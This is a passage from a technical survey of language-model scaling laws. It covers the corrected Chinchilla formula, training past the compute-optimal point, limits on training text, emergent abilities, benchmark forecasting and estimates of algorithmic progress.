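The 2022 work also had a flaw, as the values it published for its formula did not match its data well. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) showed this by recovering 240 of DeepMind's data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and fitting the formula again. DeepMind's fitting program had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made them so small that the program stopped before reaching the best fit. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed this. DeepMind's paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the formula's third term by about 13 per cent for 100 billion tokens.

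The corrected formula is

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

| | Published values | Corrected values |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Best size grows as | C^0.46 | C^0.51 |
| Best tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |
| Predicted loss, Gopher | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Predicted loss, Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |

The correction strengthens the main conclusion, because the third method now gives results that match those of the other two. For Gopher's compute, the new values give 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, almost exactly what DeepMind chose for Chinchilla. They also halve the predicted difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla to about 0.03 nats, which makes the large differences in benchmark scores harder to infer from loss.

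The original paper reported a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the third exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that this precision would have required around 600,000 training runs. With realistic uncertainty, the data are compatible with a best ratio anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for runs of 10^26 operations or more. Besiroglu and colleagues also cite work by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found that the best ratio is lower when the text is of higher quality.

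Researchers are still revising the formula. *Skaling* (2026) uses separate exponents for size and data, as in the 2022 formula, but joins the two terms the way Kaplan and colleagues did. In most of the paper's tests, this version more accurately predicted the losses of runs outside the fitted range.

### Training past the optimum

Developers soon treated the Chinchilla rule as a reference point and deliberately trained on more tokens per parameter than it recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A company that serves a model to millions of people also pays for roughly 2N operations for every token the model reads or writes, so a smaller model saves money on each token.

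Under the corrected formula, a model half Chinchilla's size, with 35 billion parameters, would reach the same loss if trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, or about 104 per parameter. Training would take 7.7 × 10^23 operations instead of 5.9 × 10^23, or 30 per cent more, but the smaller model would use 7 × 10^10 fewer operations for each token served. These savings would offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2.5 billion requests of 1,000 tokens each.

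Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, built this reasoning into the scaling law and concluded that developers expecting about a billion requests should train smaller models for longer. They also trained 47 models and found that quality was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter. But formulas fitted only to ordinary token-to-parameter ratios overestimated the benefit of so much extra text.

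Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on over 15 trillion tokens, about 1,900 per parameter, when the rule would have called for 160 billion tokens in total. In a passage quoted in the tutorial *Scaling laws*, Meta said its largest model was close to the compute-optimal size, but it trained the smaller ones "for much longer than is compute-optimal" because they then performed better for the same amount of compute in use. By the corrected formula, a 34-billion-parameter model could have reached the same loss with less than a fifth of the training compute, but it would have needed about four times as much compute to run.

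The practice spread quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in openly released models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. The ratio still varies with model size. Epoch AI's data table *training tokens per parameter* lists 96 for Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 and 26 for NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4.

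The loss remains predictable in this range. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) fitted scaling laws to small runs and used them to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, 32 times the usual ratio of tokens to parameters. The optimal model size depends on whether the compute for running the model is counted along with the compute for training it. The 2022 rule is about right for an experimental model that few people will use, but it calls for too large a model for a popular assistant.

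### Running short of text

Before 2022, compute looked like the main limit on language models. If the amount of training text has to grow as fast as the model, and developers then train on far more text than that, the supply of text becomes a limit too.

Forecasts of when training text will run out have moved later. An early estimate, based on the Chinchilla laws and the growth of models at the time, was that developers would exhaust high-quality English text by 2024. The later version of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) counts far more of the web, because researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages can be as good for training as books and other curated sources. It estimates that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. After removing poor text and allowing for some repetition, the effective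 stock is about 400 trillion. The largest training sets in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years, which gives a median date of 2028 and a likely range from 2026 to 2032. Training models on more data than is compute-optimal would make the date slightly earlier.

Developers can also use the same text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some of them for hundreds of passes through their text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. They replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data:

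D′ = U + 15 × U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

U is the number of different tokens, and R is the number of repetitions after the first pass. Four passes over the same text are worth 3.7 times as much fresh text, 16 passes are worth 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times as much. Using computer code for half of the training data also helped, even on tests in ordinary language.

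Newer measurements suggest that repeated text loses value sooner than the 2023 formula predicts. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared runs on repeated text directly with runs on fresh text. A second pass was nearly as good as new text. But repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after four or five passes for models with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes for models with 300. The 2023 formula puts that point at about 25 passes. The formula also cannot describe harmful repetition, but in about a quarter of the runs that Chai and Xiong could check, the model ended up worse than after a single pass. With the amount of text held fixed, larger models tolerated less repetition, and the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

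These limits depend on the training method, and Chai and Xiong used only one. Kim et al. (2026), in *Pre-Training Under Infinite Compute*, set no limit on compute but used only 200 million tokens. By combining repetition with stronger protection against memorizing, larger models and ensembles, they could match their standard method with about a fifth of the text. Their fitted curves suggest that the saving would persist with more text, but 200 million tokens is less than a ten-thousandth of a modern training set.

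By 2026, the earliest of the predicted dates had arrived. According to Chai and Xiong, pretraining increasingly repeats data, so the shortage has begun to affect how developers train models. Developers can still use extra compute to make up for scarce text, so the shortage has not set a hard limit, but the compute needed for the same improvement rises with each pass over the data.

### What a forecaster could have relied on

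Someone in 2020 who used that year's recipe to scale GPT-3 up to 100 times its compute would have predicted a model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. The corrected 2022 formula gives about 560 billion parameters and 9 trillion tokens, so the older recipe's parameter count was too high, and its token count too low, by a factor of about nine. In 2024, NVIDIA used nearly 60 times GPT-3's compute to train Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 9 trillion tokens. Anyone who measured progress by parameter count would have mistaken Chinchilla for a step backwards.

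The forecast of the loss was much more accurate. GPT-3's loss was close to the predicted line even though its developers had followed poor advice, because loss changes little as model size moves away from the best size for a given amount of compute. By the corrected formula, GPT-3's imbalance between model size and data raised its loss by less than 0.02 nats. This small difference also helps to explain why the mistake lasted two years, since a smooth trend in loss is weak evidence that the method behind it is the best one.

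Forecasts that used the recipe as an input contained the same error. In Cotra's report, for example, a model a thousand times larger needs only about 250 times as much text. Under the 2022 rule it needs a thousand times as much, so training it takes about four times as much compute as the report's scaling implies.

Even the trend in loss changed shape, as *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* pointed out soon after the Chinchilla paper appeared, because the 2022 formula includes the irreducible loss that the 2020 law left out. The table compares the 2020 law with the corrected formula at its best split:

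| Training compute (FLOP) | 2020 law | 2022 formula, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.64 | 2.55 |
| 10^22 | 2.10 | 2.14 |
| 10^24 | 1.66 | 1.96 |
| 10^26 | 1.32 | 1.88 |

The two teams used different text and tokenizers, so small differences between the columns are not meaningful. But at 10^26 operations, the 2020 law implies that loss can still fall a lot, while the 2022 formula predicts a loss within 0.06 nats of the minimum.

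Such disagreements are common. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that the form of the equation, the training set-up and the fitting procedure can significantly change the conclusions. It also found that many papers leave out details needed to check their results.

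## Whether falling loss predicts particular abilities

Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that a smooth fall in loss could hide abrupt changes in what models can do. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, including Kaplan, gave examples of such changes in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They argued that developers could predict a large model's loss but not exactly which abilities it would have.

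Predicting particular abilities from loss has been compared to forecasting the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a particular day. An ability can appear with no visible effect on the average loss. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on arithmetic, and the loss on those tokens falls from 3 nats to 0.1 as a model learns to add. The average loss falls by about 0.0003 nats, too little to notice on a scaling curve.

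GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from under 1 per cent in versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters to 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent in the full model. On the MMLU exam questions, versions of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per cent and the full model scored 60, while guessing gives 25. Some abilities also stay hidden until somebody tries the right prompt. The game AI Dungeon used a version of GPT-3 tuned for fantasy stories, and players found ways to make it discuss any subject.

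### Abilities that appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of such cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On a chart, the score stays near chance as compute grows, then rises well above it. (Other researchers use the word for any ability that developers did not explicitly train, such as reasoning by analogy, as *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out.)

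The table shows the scale at which some of these abilities appeared, or at which a technique started to help.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after training to write out the working | LaMDA | 40 million | 9 × 10^19 |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2 × 10^22 |
| Mathematical word problems, with written reasoning | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1 × 10^23 |
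| MMLU exam questions | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10^23 |
| Truthful answers to misleading questions | Gopher | 280 billion | 5 × 10^23 |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

GPT-3 did no better than chance on the test in the last row. Brown and colleagues suspected that its design or training objective was the cause, and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM's result corrected that diagnosis, because it beat chance with the same general design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute.

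The scale at which an ability appears depends partly on how the model is trained. A model with only 40 million parameters benefited from learning to write out the steps of eight-digit addition. Better or more plentiful training data can also lower the scale required. Meta's LLaMA-13B beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute and less than a tenth of the parameters.

### How scoring can create a jump

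Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with an independent probability p of success, and an answer counts only if every step is right. The probability of a correct answer is then p^10. In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in model size halves the loss per step, and p equals e^(−loss).

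| Relative size | Loss per step | Success on one step | Success on all ten | Average steps wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 82% | 14% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.025 | 98% | 78% | 0.2 |

The loss follows a perfect power law, but the all-or-nothing score stays near zero and then climbs steeply. If a developer had trained only the models of size 1, 10 and 10,000, the score would seem to jump from 2 to 61 per cent between the last two. Small tests exaggerate the effect. The smallest model gets about one problem in 3,000 right, so it would almost certainly score zero on a test of 100 problems.

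Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The share of fully correct answers jumped with model size, but when they scored the same answers by how many tokens separated each from the right one, performance improved smoothly. With more test problems, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance. They also produced artificial jumps in image networks by counting a reconstructed picture as a success only if its error fell below a cut-off.

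In BIG-Bench, over 92 per cent of the abilities that researchers had called emergent appeared under two scores. One gives credit only if the output matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. This figure would mean less if most tasks used those two scores anyway, though BIG-Bench often applies several scores to one task. With more than 220 tasks, about 40 scores and about ten model families, some curves would also rise sharply by chance.

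The scoring argument does not fully explain GPT-3's improvement at addition. If a three-digit sum required three independent correct digits, a rise in accuracy from 8 to 80 per cent would correspond to a rise from 43 to 93 per cent per digit. That rise is gentler, but still large for 13 times the parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that the steps in a real answer are not independent, and they did not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

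Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they could not predict from this the model size at which scores would start to rise.

People also often need the whole answer to be right. Someone who asks for a ten-step calculation wants the right final answer, and a program with one wrong line may not run. Partial credit can still help a forecaster see progress early, but small errors in predicting p, the chance of getting each step right, compound over many steps. If p turns out to be 0.93 instead of the predicted 0.90, the chance of getting all ten steps right is 48 per cent instead of 35.

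### Thresholds in the loss

Some jumps remain when researchers use graded scores. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks, repeating the tests at intervals during the three longest training runs. Models of different sizes that had reached the same loss got nearly the same scores, so loss was a better guide to ability than model size or training length.

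On eight benchmarks, including reading comprehension and factual questions, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, made up of exam questions and mathematical word problems in the two languages, scores stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, then climbed. Du and colleagues suggested that these four were simply harder.

They then rescored the exam questions by the probability each model gave to the correct option, and the threshold remained. They also used the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make a jump disappear. This score improved before the threshold, even though the models were no better at identifying the correct answers. With four options, a model that is always certain of option A and right a quarter of the time has a Brier score of 1.5. If it gives every option a probability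 of 0.25 instead, its score improves to 0.75, though its answers are still no better than chance. A smooth improvement in the Brier score can therefore hide the point at which a model starts to learn a subject.

These results suggest that both sides of the dispute were partly right. The way a benchmark is scored creates some jumps in performance, while others occur when loss falls to a particular level. But a forecaster can use such a threshold only after some model has crossed it. None of the 28 smaller models that Du and colleagues trained on up to 500 billion tokens rose clearly above chance on the four hard benchmarks, so those results alone could not have shown where the threshold lay.

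The threshold of 2.2 nats applies only to the text and tokenizer used to measure it, and a small error in a threshold greatly changes the forecast. By the corrected 2022 formula, reaching a loss of 2.1 nats takes five to six times as much compute as reaching 2.2.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the best-known test of whether a developer could predict a model's abilities before training it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts. One was of GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. The team fitted a power law plus an irreducible constant to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and made the prediction shortly after the main run began. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the fitted curve.

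The other forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. A program passes only if it works, so the scores of small models are low and uninformative. OpenAI had each model attempt every problem many times and used the logarithm of its pass rate:

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

C is training compute, and α and k are fitted constants. In the ten-step example, the logarithm undoes the compounding. The negative logarithm of the success rate on all ten steps is 8 for the smallest model, then 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 for successively larger models, which is again a power law. An improvement from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent counts as much as an improvement from 10 per cent to 100 per cent, so progress is visible long before a model is useful.

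OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to make its forecasts, which it recorded before GPT-4 had finished training. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as good for four others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The method requires small models to solve each problem at least occasionally, so it cannot forecast an ability that they lack completely.

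OpenAI said some abilities were still hard to predict. In one test, Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a past bet was sensible given the odds, even if it turned out badly. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on this test, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. GPT-4 also scored around the top 10 per cent on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor had scored around the bottom 10 per cent. The technical report contains no advance forecast of that result. Outsiders could not repeat OpenAI's forecasting because the company withheld GPT-4's size and training compute.

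### Forecasting benchmark scores

The simplest method fits an S-shaped curve to benchmark scores as a function of training compute. The curve starts near the score for guessing, rises, and levels off near the maximum. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* (Owen, 2024) tested this method by predicting larger models' scores from those of smaller ones. It converted loss into an equivalent amount of compute so that models with different balances of size and data could be compared on one scale. Predictions for models with ten times the compute were off by an average of 6 percentage points on BIG-Bench Hard as a whole, but 18 on individual BIG-Bench tasks. Averaging over many tasks lets errors in opposite directions cancel, but this doesn't help someone trying to predict one dangerous ability.

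Other researchers predict benchmark scores in two steps. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) uses small models to predict two larger models' loss on a benchmark's correct answers, then converts that loss into a score. The error was under 2 points on four tests and averaged 4 points over all tests and both larger models. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies a weakness in the second step for multiple-choice tests, because the forecast must also predict the probabilities of the wrong options, which may rise along with that of the right one.

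Ruan and colleagues (2024) proposed observational scaling laws, which need no new training runs. They used the scores of existing public models to place each model on a scale of general ability, then related that scale to performance on a new task. The method lets forecasters combine model families that get different amounts of ability from the same compute. It requires scores from many models, and it is of little use for predicting performance on a task if they all score at chance.

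Scaling laws fitted to benchmark scores often fail outside the range of their data. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) report in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* that Lourie and colleagues (2025) found only a minority of these laws extrapolate reliably. Several papers have since reported better predictions under narrower conditions.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, went back to predicting scores directly from compute. Their formula is close to OpenAI's:

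−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the score, rescaled so that guessing counts as 0. If the exponent were 0.2, for example, a model that scores 40 per cent would score 56 with ten times the compute and 69 with a hundred times. The Apple team ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. For the main test, they kept 20 training tokens per parameter and left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. The predictions were off by 2 points on average, with errors ranging from 0.5 points on science questions to 5.6 on mathematical word problems. The direct formula was also more accurate than the two-step method, in which errors from the first step carry over into the second.

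Patel and colleagues, including Dzmitry Bahdanau, looked for signs of ability in models that cannot yet solve a problem. They gave a model an expert's written solution and measured how well it predicted each token, such as how often the expert's next token was among its five most probable. A model may rank the crucial step as likely long before it can produce that step unaided. They then used these measurements from the early part of a single training run to predict scores at the end, after 18 times as many steps. The typical error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 when they predicted from loss and 5.5 from compute.

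In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) replaced the formula with a small neural network trained on 144 earlier runs to predict how scores develop. Given the scores from the first fifth of a new run and the model's loss on individual tokens, the network predicted later scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 2.0 points. The average error for S-shaped curves was 3.6 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave them the true future loss. Their error was about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on repeats of familiar runs.

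| Source | What it predicted | Distance | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen | BIG-Bench Hard, average | 10 times the compute | 6 |
| Owen | Individual BIG-Bench tasks | 10 times the compute | 18 |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 12 benchmarks | up to 6.7 times the compute | 2.0 |
| Patel and colleagues | 10 multiple-choice benchmarks | 18 times the steps, same run | 2.4 |
| Hu and colleagues | 66 tasks | rest of a run, after the first fifth | 2.0 |

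The errors in these rows are not directly comparable because the tests and distances differ. The three smallest come from experiments that kept the training method the same or predicted the rest of a run already under way. Those conditions are realistic for a developer deciding whether to continue a run, but less so for an outsider predicting next year's models, whose designers may change the data, the architecture and the training method. Patel and colleagues also had not tried to extrapolate scores on hard reasoning tests. An error of 18 points is large, since ten times the compute raised the score by only 16 points in the invented example above.

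Training choices explain some of the differences between models with similar compute. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared 92 open models and found that adding details of their design and training data improved predictions of performance by 3 to 28 per cent over using size and token count alone. The mix of training text involved trade-offs, and a share of 15 to 25 per cent computer code seemed to give the best balance between programming and language tasks.

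Post-training, the later stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, complicates forecasts further. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the best score that developers could realistically reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, rather than the score of a single model. Using about 7,000 models, they fitted a curve that 98 per cent of the scores should fall below. For 10^24 operations, the curve gives 83 per cent on a test of following instructions and 54 per cent on the hardest problems in MATH.

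Each curve was tested on models released in the following three months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. On mathematics, newer models beat the curve too often, and the best attainable score for the same pretraining compute kept rising. Pretrained models were close to the curve on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, but far below it on mathematics, where post-training made much more difference.

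## How much progress came from the Transformer and how much from compute

Models trained with the same amount of compute have kept getting better, because developers have found better network designs, training methods and data. Anyone who extrapolates from past progress needs to know how much of it came from these improvements and how much from larger training runs. The two contributions are hard to separate, because the Transformer's advantage over earlier networks seems to grow with the size of the run.

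### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain.

Suppose an old method needs 8 × 10^22 operations to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 2 × 10^22. The gain is 4. If a developer uses the new method in a run of 10^24 operations, the effective compute is 4 × 10^24, the amount the old method would have needed for the same result. If the next run uses ten times as much compute and a further improvement with a gain of 2, effective compute rises 20-fold.

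This arithmetic treats each gain as constant. The developer measured the gain of 4 at 2 × 10^22 operations and applied it to a run 50 times as large, where the true gain could be 2 or 10.

### The estimate of 22,000

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the total gain from published results. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with their sizes, amounts of training text and losses on standard collections of Wikipedia articles and newspaper text. Then they fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which parameters and tokens become more productive every year:

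L = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the yearly rates at which better methods increase the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of text. Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent range of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

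Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. Because the two factors multiply, researchers compare them by their logarithms. A million is 10 to the power of 6 and 22,000 is about 10 to the power of 4.3, so the increase in training compute accounts for 58 per cent of the growth. In a separate calculation based on predicted perplexity, Ho and colleagues attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement to larger models and datasets.

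They also estimated that the Transformer's gain over other designs, mostly recurrent networks, was a factor of 7.2, with a range from 3.3 to 46. That equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate, which is a modest share given that every leading language model uses the Transformer.

The figure of 22,000 is an extrapolation. No comparison in the data shows a gain of even 10,000, and Ho and colleagues warned that some methods might help only at certain scales. Their approach also can't separate better methods from better text.

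Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that the formula wrongly assumes all developers in the same year have equally good methods. Developers choose how much text and compute to use partly based on how good their methods are. If those with better methods also use more text, the fit attributes some of the gains from methods to text and underestimates progress in methods. If better methods allow developers to use less text, the fit overestimates that progress. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45 per cent a year was estimated at 16.5 per cent when the correlation between text and quality of methods was 0.5, and at 93 per cent when it was −0.5.

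Whitfill found a hint that the estimate is too high. Experiments that hold methods fixed give an exponent for data of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Ho and colleagues calculate the growth rate b by dividing the yearly improvement by this exponent, so if the exponent is nine times too small, the rate is nine times too high. Dividing the rate by nine would reduce the total gain from 22,000-fold to about 3-fold.

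Whitfill called this a first-pass estimate, and it is probably too pessimistic. Ho and colleagues' preferred formula has no term for irreducible loss, which lowers fitted exponents even without selection bias. They reported that adding the term did not change the halving time, so a low exponent does not necessarily mean the estimated rate is inflated. Still, the objection applies to nearly every estimate drawn from published models. Experiments avoid it because the researcher decides how much compute each method gets.

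### Testing the parts one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, revised 2026), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats.

| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each sub-layer | after each sub-layer | 1.87 |
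| AdamW optimizer | SGD, a simpler optimizer | 1.67 |
| Rotated queries and keys | sines and cosines added to the input | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU feed-forward layer | GeLU feed-forward layer | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalization | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Current learning-rate schedules | older schedules | under 1.05 |

The gains were smaller in combination. Based on tests of each part alone, going back to the older activation, normalization, position signal and learning-rate schedule together should have increased the compute needed by a factor of 3.55, but the measured increase was a factor of 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Testing parts one at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributed.

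The entire step from an LSTM to the modern Transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain at this scale, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7. Multiplying 7.9 by rough published estimates for mixture-of-experts models (2), better data (3) and better tokenizers (1.6) brings the total to about 76, far short of 22,000.

A University of Chicago team had found similarly small effects. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a combined gain of about 3.5 from three improvements to a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The team estimated from earlier work that the Transformer brought a gain of 10 to 50 at large scale, and suspected that the benefits of the biggest advances appear only with a lot of compute.

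### How the LSTM falls behind

To test that suspicion, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes on the same web text, the largest with 20.5 million and 29 million parameters. They assumed an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats and fitted a power law to the best runs of each design:

- LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
- modern Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The Transformer's exponent is larger, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. To match an LSTM trained with C operations, a Transformer needs operations in proportion to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's therefore grows as C^0.28, nearly doubling whenever the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer at a loss of 5.3 nats, and 29 times as much at 4.4 nats. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2017 gives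 a ratio of about 77.

A Transformer with 2017 components had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern Transformer's. Changing the optimizer also made little difference to the exponent. This evidence suggests that replacing recurrence changed how well models used additional compute, while later refinements mostly reduced the compute needed by a constant factor.

Earlier studies disagree about whether a model's design can change the exponent. Hestness and colleagues' nearly equal exponents came from two recurrent networks, so they don't conflict with this result. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a 2022 study of translation that found little change across designs, and a 2021 study of speech in which Transformers scaled more steeply than LSTMs. In several theories of scaling, the exponent depends mainly on the data, which would make an effect this large unlikely.

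Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs fall behind on later tokens, which suggests a reason for a widening gap, since a larger Transformer can learn to use distant text that an LSTM has lost. But Gundlach and colleagues trained on passages of only 128 tokens, where an LSTM should do fairly well, so a factor of 29 is somewhat surprising. Part of it may come from their particular LSTM, which had one layer and was trained with the error signal carried back only 32 tokens. They chose one layer because two did worse in their tests. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledged that more extensive tuning might narrow the gap.

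### Rebuilding the total

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable model's training run in 2023. The reconstruction has three factors:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, by logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with the 2020 split of compute | 352 | 72% |
| The 2022 correction to that split | 3.7 | 16% |
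| Improvements with a fixed gain | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction together account for 88 per cent. Both gains depend on scale. The 2020 advice that Chinchilla corrected did little harm to small models but left large ones increasingly short of training text.

The total is much less certain than the table suggests. The largest LSTM run took about 10^17 operations by the rule C ≈ 6ND, so the reconstruction extends the LSTM's line to about 100,000 times that compute. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, with the measured loss at 10^16 operations unchanged, the total would be 485 or 35,860. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two scale-dependent changes kept a majority share throughout this range, so the share is more robust than the total. But that test assumes that the power laws continue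 to hold at larger scales.

The Chinchilla factor is probably too high. Gundlach and colleagues calculated it from the values DeepMind originally published, and the corrected values give about 2.4. Their calculation also compares the best split with a model of 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, less than one token per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, so developers had not followed the 2020 advice that far. Using 2.4 lowers the total to about 2,200 and leaves the share of the two changes at about 88 per cent.

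Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts designs as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which this gain also grows with compute. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 operations, the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. These estimates differ widely, but if either is right, Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction understates how much of the progress depended on scale.

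Gundlach and colleagues compare their total for 2012 to 2023 with Ho and colleagues' 22,000, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. But the 22,000 figure starts in 2014. With a halving every 8.4 months, the total for the full eleven years would be more than 50,000, leaving a factor of about 16 unexplained.

### The case for better data

Better training text could fill much of that gap. Researchers have to keep the text fixed when they compare designs by loss, so their experiments don't measure gains from improving it. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* discusses an essay in which Beren Millidge argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and text generated by other models for training.

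Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from newer text and newer model recipes between 2019 and 2025. For each year they chose one published recipe and one public text collection, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 operations. Loss on different collections isn't comparable, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. Newer text was worth a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes a factor of 3.7.

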